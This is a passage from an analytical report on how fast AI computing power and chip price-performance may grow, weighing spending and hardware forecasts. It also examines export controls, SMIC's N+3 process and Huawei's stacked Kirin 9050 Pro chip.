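Epoch AI estimated both factors for 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It multiplied each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so running 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit doesn't raise a chip's score. On this measure, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years.

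The spending column below adds up Epoch's quarterly figures.

| Year | Chip spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 |
| 2025 | 196 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 |

Buyers got about twelve times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2023, and about two-thirds of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending.

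The 49 percent figure is an average of two very different periods. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. From the first quarter of the series to the last, it rose 2.5-fold, or about 40 percent a year. But a longer comparison also gives 49 percent a year. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip sold from 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016.

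An earlier study by Epoch AI found slower growth. Across 470 graphics processors released from 2006 to 2021, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 33 percent a year. For processors used in machine-learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years, but Epoch suspected that the faster rate arose because researchers had begun choosing better processors.

The recent jump in performance per dollar came without a new class of process node. The H100 and the Blackwell chips in the GB300 both belong to the 5nm class, but the GB300 gives 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. Prices also affect this measure. Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, partly because Google pays for manufacturing and its partner's margin, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

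### The same growth counted in wafers

Compute can also be projected from the supply of chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, divided the expected growth in a leading AI company's compute into three factors:

- Throughput per unit of chip area would grow 1.35-fold a year.
- The total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year.
- The company's share of the world's AI compute would grow 1.5-fold a year.

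Together, the two factors give growth of about 3.3-fold a year, or 3.4-fold by Dean's own rounding. Transistor density contributes to the first factor. For the second, Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity to double each year, then reduced that rate by a factor of 1.2 because both were getting harder to make.

Dean's figures for the whole industry show that the two methods agree. He projects that yearly production will rise 30-fold from 2023 to 2027, from the equivalent of 2 million H100s to 60 million. Spending on AI data centres rises 9.1-fold and the cost of an H100's worth of computing falls to 30 percent of its 2023 level, which together give about 30-fold growth. Multiplying the 8.3-fold rise in chip area by the 3.6-fold rise in throughput per area gives the same result.

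The third factor, a company's share of the world's AI compute, has to stop growing. If the leading company has 20 percent at the end of 2027, as Dean projects, growth of 1.5-fold a year would bring its share to 100 percent four years later.

The second factor may slow sooner than he expected. AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023, and he thought they would need no more than about 40 percent by 2027. After that, he expected a wafer shortage to cut growth in production to about 1.25-fold a year. SemiAnalysis forecast an N3 shortage for the second half of 2026, which suggests that the wafer limit arrived about a year early, although N3 is only one of the two nodes.

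### Growing budgets and flat ones

The 35 percent case roughly continues the old trend, while the 15 percent case is closer to what smaller transistors can still contribute. On imec's roadmap, logic density grows about 10 percent a year from N2 to A3. If wafer prices stayed flat and better design added 5 percent a year, price-performance would grow about 15 percent a year.

| Hardware gain per year | Yearly growth if spending doubles | Years to a tenfold gain if spending doubles | Years to a tenfold gain if spending is flat |
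|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | × 2.3 | 2.8 | 16.5 |
| 35% | × 2.7 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 49% | × 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The drop from 35 to 15 percent delays a tenfold gain in compute by about five months if spending doubles each year, and by nearly nine years if spending stays flat.

These figures are for the computing power a year's budget can buy. The total computing done over several years keeps growing even without better chips. Lu derived a formula for a fixed yearly budget and an efficiency that doubles β times a year:

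C(t) / C₀ = 1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)

Here C₀ is the amount of computing that one year's budget supports at the starting efficiency. Lu defines the budget as energy, but the formula works equally for dollars. After ten years, total computing is 65 times C₀ if hardware improves 35 percent a year, 23 times if it improves 15 percent, and 11 times if it doesn't improve.

The effect on a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, is smaller still, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. With the exponent in Lu's example, 65 times as much training compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 23 percent, and 23 times as much cuts it by 18 percent. However, a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in what a model can do.

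### Forecasts built on the size of an atom

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) was an attempt to find out when graphics processors would stop improving. Its authors fitted a model to 1,948 processors released from 2006 to 2021. They started with 21 possible predictors and kept two, the number of cores and the process size in nanometres:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 · log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 · log₁₀(process size)

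In this equation, doubling the number of cores makes a processor about 1.9 times as fast, while halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it 1.3 times as fast. The number of cores alone explains 93.6 percent of the variation in speed, and adding process size raises that only to 95 percent. Smaller transistors also increased speed indirectly, by making room for the extra cores.

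The forecast then runs in two stages. Transistors shrink at the old rate until they reach a limit, which the model draws at random, mostly from between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The lower end is slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until they reach roughly the historical minimum of 600,000 per core. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Progress stopped between 2027 and 2035, at a speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) in 32-bit arithmetic.

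The forecast behind that ceiling covers ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out Tensor Cores. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in such arithmetic, just below the bottom of the range. The H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and Blackwell 2.5 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits with Tensor Cores, so those speeds don't show that chips have passed the ceiling. The H100 is about 15 times as fast in that mode. If that ratio held, the ceiling for AI work would be roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and Blackwell would already be within that range.

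A more serious problem is that process size is a marketing label. imec's A7 node, named for 7 angstroms, would reach the 0.7-nanometre "limit" with its gates still 42 nanometres apart. Epoch AI knew that process size wasn't a real dimension, but defended using it because it had closely followed the smallest real dimensions in the past. That is a fair reason to use it to describe old chips, but not to treat the size of an atom as a limit on it. The model also leaves out stacked chips and treats processor size as fixed, so it can't account for Blackwell's second die.

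The report converts the ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over a three-year life, which must be a mistake. That is the number of operations one chip would perform in three years, not yet divided by its price. For a $10,000 chip, the result would be about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

Other forecasters expected prices to fall much further. Epoch AI cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who studied when AI might become transformative, that the price of computation would level off only after falling about a millionfold. If computation per dollar grew 35 percent a year, that would take 46 years.

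*The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, gave a similar warning. It estimated that transistors would keep shrinking for less than a decade, because of heat fluctuations in very short gates and the limits of lithography. In its optimistic scenario, stacked chips would keep Moore's law going until 2040, and peak speed would rise by five orders of magnitude from 2022. In its pessimistic scenario, speed would rise a hundredfold by 2030 and then stop rising.

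A hundredfold gain by 2030 and a hundred-thousandfold gain by 2040 are both too high for the trend the essay starts from, in which processor speed doubles about every two years. That trend would give an 11-fold gain from 2023 to 2030 and a 360-fold gain by 2040. The higher numbers fit a doubling every year. The "pessimistic" scenario is therefore quite optimistic until 2030.

The essay's other limit was far too low. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years while processor speed grew 90,000-fold. The essay calculated that the compute used in training runs could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if the runs were not to spend ever longer waiting for data. Yet by the estimates in the next part of this section, developers were training models with about 15 times GPT-4's compute by 2024. They did so by adding processors, each with its own memory and bandwidth. Communication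 between processors gets harder as their number rises, but it didn't limit growth to anything near threefold.

### The argument over a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post by Nesov (2025), treats the slowdown as a question of money rather than physics. It estimates the size and cost of the largest training systems, with speeds given for 16-bit arithmetic and costs that include buildings and networks.

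| Year | Chips | Speed (FLOP/s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend holds | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

The compute of AI training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improved only about 1.4-fold a year, while the cost of a system grew 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

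The date of the second 2,000-fold gain depends heavily on how fast hardware improves. At 49 percent a year, the gain takes 19 years from 2028 and arrives in 2047. At 15 percent a year, it takes 54 years and arrives after 2080.

Most people who replied to the post accepted that growth would slow, but some expected a milder slowdown. One, using the same three supply factors as Dean, guessed that after 2028 chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware efficiency 1.2-fold. Together these give growth of 1.56-fold a year, which brings the date forward to about 2045. The two estimates are closer than they look, because budget growth of 11 percent a year would be enough to reconcile them.

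Another reply suggested that competition could remove Nvidia's profit margin. Nesov answered that even a 60 percent cut in a system's cost would save less than three of the 22 years. He also doubted that such one-time gains should be added to the trend, since much of Moore's law probably consisted of them. He is likely right about that, because Moore's own accounting from 1975 was largely a list of such gains.

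A one-time gain equals more years of progress when the trend is slow, though. A 2.5-fold drop in price, about the gap between the GB300 and Google's TPU v6e, equals 2.3 years of progress at 49 percent a year and 6.6 years at 15 percent.

Investors may slow the growth of compute before they reach a limit on what they can pay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of processors takes about half a year, building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see results before paying for the next step therefore wait longer each time. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. With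 the longer lead times, Epoch expects OpenAI to reach that level around 2035, with average growth of about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

Forecasts of a spending plateau have a poor record so far. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia predicted that sales of AI data-centre chips would rise from $207 billion that year to only $286 billion in 2030, growth of less than 7 percent a year. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers were spending at a rate of $240 billion a year in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. It is still reasonable to expect a plateau eventually, because spending can't grow much faster than the economy forever.

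### Three projections for the 2030s

Huang, Gelsinger and the others in the dispute over Moore's law have not published projections of AI compute for the 2030s, but their positions suggest different rates. The table translates them into growth in price-performance. The rates are illustrations, chosen as follows:

- If Moore's law has ended, cheaper transistors contribute nothing, and price-performance improves 15 percent a year through better design and lower power.
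- If it continues at Gelsinger's pace of a doubling every three years, and throughput per dollar keeps up with transistor counts, the rate is 26 percent.
- If system design has replaced it, the 49 percent of recent years continues.

| Position | Gain per year | Gain in ten years, flat spending | Gain in ten years, spending up 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | 15% | × 4 | × 10 |
| Continuing | 26% | × 10 | × 26 |
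| Replaced | 49% | × 54 | × 140 |

The first row could still be too high. Someone who thinks that transistors have stopped getting cheaper and that designers are running out of ideas should expect less than 15 percent. The second row is optimistic for the view it represents, because density on imec's roadmap grows much more slowly than the row assumes, and wafer prices have also risen. The third row would require engineers to repeat something like the step from the H100 to the GB300 about every two years. Some of the changes behind that step, such as adding a second large die, will be hard to repeat at the same price.

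A rate between those in the first two rows therefore seems most likely for the 2030s, with occasional jumps when margins fall or a new design succeeds. At 20 percent a year and flat spending, compute would grow about sixfold in the decade, an increase that took less than two years at the growth rates of 2024 and 2025.

### When money is not the limit

The calculations with growing budgets assume that buyers can always get more chips by paying more. If wafers are scarce, extra spending mostly raises their price, and progress depends on how much computing fits on each wafer, so the slowdown matters even while budgets are rising. With chip production growing 25 percent a year, Dean's figure for the years after 2027, a tenfold gain in compute takes 4.4 years if throughput per area grows 35 percent a year and 6.3 years if it grows 15 percent. The slower rate therefore adds about two years, compared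 with five months when spending doubles every year and chip supply keeps up.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), written to accompany a scenario about Europe's position in AI, expects such limits to slow yearly growth in global AI compute from 3.4-fold in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. It measures compute by the electricity it uses, and projects that capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. By then the world would have around 700 EUV machines. If half their capacity went to AI from 2026 on, they could supply chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts, so the forecast is close to the limit. It also names memory and packaging as bottlenecks.

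A shortage of EUV machines also makes shrinking transistors less attractive. New nodes tend to need more EUV exposures per wafer, so a factory with a fixed number of machines makes fewer wafers. A new node therefore increases total computing power only if the gain per wafer more than makes up for the lost wafers.

Where electricity is the limit, operations per joule matter most. The power savings TSMC claims from N5 to A14 amount to about 14 percent more operations per joule each year. If data-centre power also grew 25 percent a year, a tenfold gain in computing would take about six and a half years. Dean expected faster progress, with the power needed for an H100's worth of computing falling from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, or 24 percent more computing per watt each year. With the same growth in data-centre power, the tenfold gain would then take a little over five years.

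Slower progress benefits chip owners by keeping old chips useful for longer. If price-performance grows 35 percent a year, a five-year-old chip gives only 22 percent as much computing per dollar of its original price as a new one. At 15 percent a year, it gives 50 percent. Owners would replace their chips less often, so the total in use would fall less than yearly purchases would.

Spending and hardware progress also affect each other. Chipmakers fund research and new factories largely from sales, and each step has needed more research than the last. If sales stop growing, research budgets probably will too, and hardware gains will shrink when AI developers most depend on them. This makes the combination of flat spending and 35 percent gains less likely than the table of scenarios implies. The effect would take years to show, because companies will keep releasing chips and processes they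 paid for during the boom.

Better algorithms could do the most to offset a hardware slowdown. If they kept halving the compute needed for a given result every 16 months, the rate once measured for image recognition, they would multiply effective compute by 1.68 a year. With flat spending, a tenfold gain in effective compute would then take 2.8 years if hardware improved 35 percent a year and 3.5 years if it improved 15 percent, which would shrink the nine-year delay to eight months.

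But researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. The model forecasts time horizons, which the research organisation METR uses to measure the length of tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take humans. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates must be proportional. If so, time horizons would take 3.3 times as long to double if compute growth fell from 2.7-fold a year to 1.35-fold, and seven times as long if it fell to 1.15-fold.

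The model assumes that AI systems can't speed up algorithmic research enough to do without more compute, so it isn't evidence against that possibility. The effects of a slowdown would also take time to show. Someone replying to Nesov guessed that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. If that guess is right, a plateau in compute around 2029 would become obvious in AI systems around 2031 or 2032.

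## Chipmakers behind the frontier and export controls

A chipmaker six years behind the leader has an eighth of the leader's transistor density if density doubles every two years, but more than a third of it if density doubles every four. Export controls on chipmaking tools work largely by delaying a country's progress, so each year of delay harms the country less when leading chips improve more slowly.

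If a chipmaker is L years behind the leader and chip density doubles every T years, the leader's chips are 2^(L/T) times as dense. The table gives the result for a lag of six years.

| Doubling time | Basis | Leader's advantage in density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Moore's 1975 forecast | × 8 |
| 4 years | Illustration | × 2.8 |
| 6.4 years | TSMC's densest logic from N5 to N2, lower estimate | × 1.9 |
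| 11 years | TSMC's plan from N2 to A14 | × 1.5 |

Slower progress also narrows the gap in power use between lagging and leading chips. When the energy efficiency of computing doubled every 1.57 years, a chip six years behind the frontier used 14 times as much power for the same work. TSMC's recent claims imply a doubling every five years, which would reduce that to 2.3 times as much.

This argument depends on the lag staying at six years. But the leaders slowed down because each step got harder, and a follower has to take similar steps with worse tools. If the follower slows down more than the leaders did, its lag grows and it loses some or all of the benefit.

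### What the controls block

The Netherlands has never licensed the export of ASML's EUV machines to China, so Chinese factories have to print their finest patterns with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. In late 2020, US rules stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Until then, Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, among the first to use its N5 process (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, SemiAnalysis). Other US rules restrict sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and the most powerful AI chips, although Washington has repeatedly changed which AI chips they cover.

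The United States also restricted design software for advanced chips in 2022. It imposed much broader limits in 2025 but lifted them within two months as part of a trade deal. Huawei still can't buy Western design tools because it is on a US trade blacklist. It has designed several phone chips with Chinese software instead.

Some equipment for stacking chips is easier to get. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that bond single dies to a wafer, according to B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, quoted in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Machines that bond two whole wafers, such as those from Austria's EVG, are more accessible, and the Chinese firms Naura and Piotech now make bonding tools too.

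### SMIC's N+3 process

SMIC, which makes Huawei's phone chips, introduced its N+2 process in Huawei phones in late 2023 and its successor, N+3, two years later in the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process from a teardown and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner's teardown supports this, with a density of 113.4 MTr/mm², 18 percent below that of N5, TSMC's 5nm process. TechInsights and Ahmad and Wagner's firm are rivals, so their agreement is good evidence.

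TSMC passed that density between N7 in 2018 and N5 in 2020, which puts SMIC five to seven years behind. Yet TSMC's N2 is only 2.1 times as dense as N+3 on the lower estimate and 2.8 times on TechInsights' estimate. If density had kept doubling every two years, a six-year lag would have produced an eightfold gap, so the slowdown has already helped SMIC a great deal.

The gap in memory is smaller still. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest memory cell in N+3 covers 0.026 square micrometres, 24 percent more than the 0.021 of the cell in N2. The N+3 figure is approximate because they calculated it from measurements of a larger type of cell.

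SMIC is not catching up with TSMC, however. N+2 had a cell height of 252 nanometres and a gate pitch of about 63, compared with 228 and 57 for N+3. If the cells in both processes are the same number of pitches wide, Bohr's formula gives N+2 about 93 MTr/mm², which makes N+3 22 percent denser. SMIC took two years to make that gain. At that rate density doubles about every seven years, slightly slower than TSMC's pace since N5.

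### Fine lines from coarse light

A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. N+3 has wires 32.5 nanometres apart. To make them, SMIC appears to use self-aligned patterning:

1. The machine prints temporary lines at a wide spacing.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film, then etches the film so that it remains only on the sides of each line.
3. It dissolves the temporary lines, which leaves two thin walls for every line it printed.
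4. It either etches this pattern into the layer below or uses the walls as new temporary lines and repeats the process.

One round halves the spacing, from 80 nanometres to 40. Two rounds quarter it, so temporary lines 128 nanometres apart give the 32-nanometre spacing of N+3's fins. This leaves long parallel stripes, which the factory has to cut into separate pieces with further masks. Each mask has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres.

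The extra rounds of coating and etching take time and tie up machines, and each could spoil the wafer. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but as an illustration, if a process needed 20 extra steps and each ruined 1 percent of the dies, 18 percent of the dies would be lost. Small errors also carry over from one round to the next. In N+3's finest layer, Ahmad and Wagner found wires whose widths alternated between 21.5 and 24 nanometres, which they take as a sign that the layer was made in two rounds.

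N+3 fits 38 percent fewer transistors into a given area than the densest cells of Intel's 18A. Its finest wires are about 10 percent closer together than those in Intel's first 18A chips, and TechSoda mistook this difference for a 10 percent lead in transistor density.

The finest wires in N+3 only make connections inside a cell. A cell's height depends on a higher layer of wires, which carries signals between cells. The wires in that layer are 40 nanometres apart, and a cell is 5.7 times that spacing tall, or 228 nanometres.

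SMIC can still make denser chips without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach 137.8 MTr/mm², the density of TSMC's N5, if SMIC used two rounds of patterning on more layers. An N+5 with contacts on the back of the wafer could reach 163.6 MTr/mm². They expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did. Even if N+4 arrived in 2028, TSMC's A14 would be at least twice as dense, so the gap would be about the same as now.

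Density also understates SMIC's disadvantage. Apple's efficiency core is 20 percent faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro's largest core on integer work and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it 5.4 times as efficient. Part of that gap comes from Apple's chip design, and slower progress in frontier manufacturing doesn't remove that part. The core in Apple's 2020 M1 was 57 percent faster than Huawei's at about the same power, although its N5 process is only 21 percent denser than SMIC's N+3.

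### Two dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro

On 7 September 2026, Huawei unveiled the Kirin 9050 Pro in a tri-fold phone. It is the first chip with LogicFolding, He Tingbo's method of spreading circuits over two bonded layers of silicon. Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) describes the chip as a way around the US equipment controls.

The two stacked dies in Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro are the same size, 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, or about 121 square millimetres each, according to the Chinese site IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die does the computing and is made on the N+3 process, while the lower die holds the cache and external connections and is made on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

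The bonds between Huawei's dies are 1.5 micrometres apart. That spacing allows 444,000 bonds per square millimetre, or about 54 million over the whole die, consistent with the figure of more than 50 million in 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). Only about a tenth of the bonds carry signals. TSMC's stacking now uses a spacing of 6 micrometres, so Huawei fits 16 times as many bonds into the same area.

Yang says Huawei bonds whole wafers, a method it can get the tools for. But this means the factory can't reject bad dies before joining them. If 70 percent of the dies on each wafer work and the flaws are independent, both dies work in only 49 percent of the pairs. Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, perhaps because few pairs pass their tests, though a high price alone could also explain it.

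Teardowns raise doubts about how much logic Huawei has folded. Downing (2026) notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache and external connections. That resembles AMD's 3D V-Cache, but Huawei has divided each major block between the dies, so the largest core's cache lies directly under the circuits that use it. He herself calls the first version deliberately conservative, with folding only along the most important signal paths.

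Shorter wires seem to have saved power. Huawei claims that the largest core uses 41 percent less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at the same performance, with its voltage cut from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Since switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, the lower voltage alone would save about 33 percent. The rest could come from shorter wires and fewer circuits to boost signals along them.

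Huawei also says the core covers 62.5 percent of its former area. At 59 percent of the former power, its heat per square millimetre falls by 5.6 percent, as Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*. This partly answers the objection that stacked logic must overheat, but only at equal performance. The data come from Huawei's own paper, which has not been peer reviewed.

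### What 238 million transistors per square millimetre means

Huawei claims that the new chip raised density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm². Both figures come from a formula more generous than Bohr's:

density = 2 / (gate pitch · cell height)

This density formula assumes that every gate position in a row holds two transistors and that barriers between cells take up no space. With N+3's gate pitch of 57 nanometres and cell height of 228 nanometres, it gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Huawei's 155 and SemiAnalysis's 113.4 are therefore different measures of the same process. Multiplying one of Huawei's figures by 0.737 converts it to Bohr's measure, as long as cell widths stay the same.

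The 238 figure is footprint density, which counts both layers over the same area. It averages 119 per layer, less than the old chip had in its single layer. Two full layers of N+3 logic would reach about 310. The new chip falls short of that because its lower die uses an older process and is mostly cache. The power and signal connections through that die also take up about 8 percent of its usable area. Since the formula describes logic cells, the 238 is better read as an equivalent density than as a count of the chip's transistors.

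Reports disagree about the size of the gain. According to *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, Huawei gave a figure of 53.5 percent at a briefing in October, which matches the rise from 155 to 238. He's paper rounds it to 55 percent. But the Russian article *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026), citing the site Huawei Central, gives a gain of 28 percent over an unnamed earlier processor.

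A 28 percent rise to 238 implies a starting density of 186, which doesn't match the published figure for any earlier Kirin. The same article also gives a 42 percent performance gain over that processor, but according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), Huawei's 42 percent compares the whole phone with one that used the older Kirin 9020. The article's baselines are therefore probably mixed up, and 53.5 percent over the Kirin 9030 Pro is the figure to use. However, Notebookcheck lists the Kirin 9030 Pro at 125, which would make the gain 90 percent.

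The table gives the main figures on both measures. The 2031 target is the basis for Huawei's claim that it will match the density of a 1.4nm process.

| Chip | Layers | Huawei's formula (MTr/mm²) | Bohr's formula (MTr/mm²) | Bohr's formula, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro, 2025 | 1 | 155 | 114 | 114 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, 2026 | 2 | 238 | 175 | 88 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | 2 or 3 | 400 | 295 | 147 or 98 |
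| AMD MI450X, 2026 | 2 | about 620 | 460 | 230 |

Wccftech gives Huawei's 2031 density target as more than 400 and Ahmad and Wagner give it as 295, but these are the same target under the conversion above. The 295 figure is within the 280 to 300 expected of TSMC's A14 in 2028, though Huawei needs at least two layers to reach that density and A14 would need only one.

Huawei might be able to meet the target if it adds a third layer. Ahmad and Wagner read the roadmap as showing density rising 37 percent, from 215 in 2030 to 295 in 2031. They think this would take a third layer, some use of EUV or a much denser DUV process. Huawei plans to reduce the bond spacing to 1 micrometre in 2027 and says it is exploring more layers. But its planned phone chips for 2028 and later exist only as designs, and the paper by He gives a less specific timeline, with density rising towards 400 between 2026 and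 2035.

### Ascend and the larger cluster

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI processors until the Ascend 990, due around 2030. Until then, it plans to rely on chiplets and ordinary stacking. Huawei's roadmap has the Ascend 910C in 2025 and the 950 in 2026.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C processors, while Nvidia's rack has 72 Blackwell packages. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that each Ascend was about a third as fast as a Blackwell package, but that the whole system was roughly 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack and used about four times the power. Huawei's system therefore used more than twice as much energy per operation as Nvidia's.

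A system of this kind depends on fast links. Huawei claims that its network cuts the delay in reaching another processor's memory from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds. It also says its optical modules carry 8 terabits per second and extend the links from less than a metre to 100 metres, so the processors don't all have to fit in one rack.

Using more chips is harder when wafers are scarce, and poor yields hurt large AI dies most. At an illustrative rate of 0.3 flaws per square centimetre, about 70 percent of 121-square-millimetre dies would work, but only about 9 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Using chiplets and selling partly broken dies would recover some of the loss.

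LogicFolding also uses more silicon per chip. The Kirin 9050 Pro contains 241 square millimetres of silicon, while Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 at about 140. If wafer supply limits production, Huawei gives up about 1.7 ordinary chips for each folded one. That may be acceptable for an expensive phone, but Huawei also needs wafers for its Ascend AI chips.

High-bandwidth memory is another constraint. US rules restrict imports, so Chinese makers have to develop their own. The best known of them, CXMT, supplied ordinary memory for some of the Kirin 9030 phones that SemiAnalysis took apart. The density of that memory was roughly one generation behind that of the memory Samsung has mass-produced since 2022. High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because many such dies have to be stacked.

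### How much a slower frontier helps

Khan and Mann made the main argument for the controls in their 2020 CSET report. They argued that older chips use so much more electricity that a country without leading-edge chips can't develop and run advanced AI at a competitive cost. Because the United States and a few allies dominate the supply chain, export controls could preserve their advantage.

The slowdown has weakened this argument. A 700-watt chip might run for five years on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips six years behind use 14 times as much power for the same work, the extra electricity costs about $32,000, five times Epoch AI's estimate of a B200's production cost. If they use 2.3 times as much, the extra cost is about $3,200. A buyer who can't get better chips could afford that, provided the data centre can get the power.

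Stacking does less to close the gap, because TSMC's customers can stack dies too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, which stacks an N2 die on an N3P die, already has a footprint density of 460 MTr/mm² on Bohr's measure, more than 50% above Huawei's target for 2031. Firms with access to better processes could also adopt folding itself. Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license patents behind LogicFolding.

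For AI, the number of chips may matter more than their density. A country's new computing power depends on how many wafers it processes, what share of the dies work and how much each die can do. Slower progress at the frontier helps chipmakers behind it catch up only on the last of these. Suppose the leaders' chips are 2.1 times as dense as SMIC's and the leaders process ten times as many wafers for AI (an illustrative figure). At equal yields, the leaders make 21 times as many transistors. If SMIC caught up completely in density, the leaders would still make ten times as many.

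Export controls on chipmaking tools still matter when leading-edge chips improve slowly, because they limit how many wafers China can process and how cheaply. The most important development may be that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. This could let more factories make advanced Chinese chips, though it won't make the chips denser. Ahmad and Wagner point out that it would also make sanctions aimed only at SMIC less effective.
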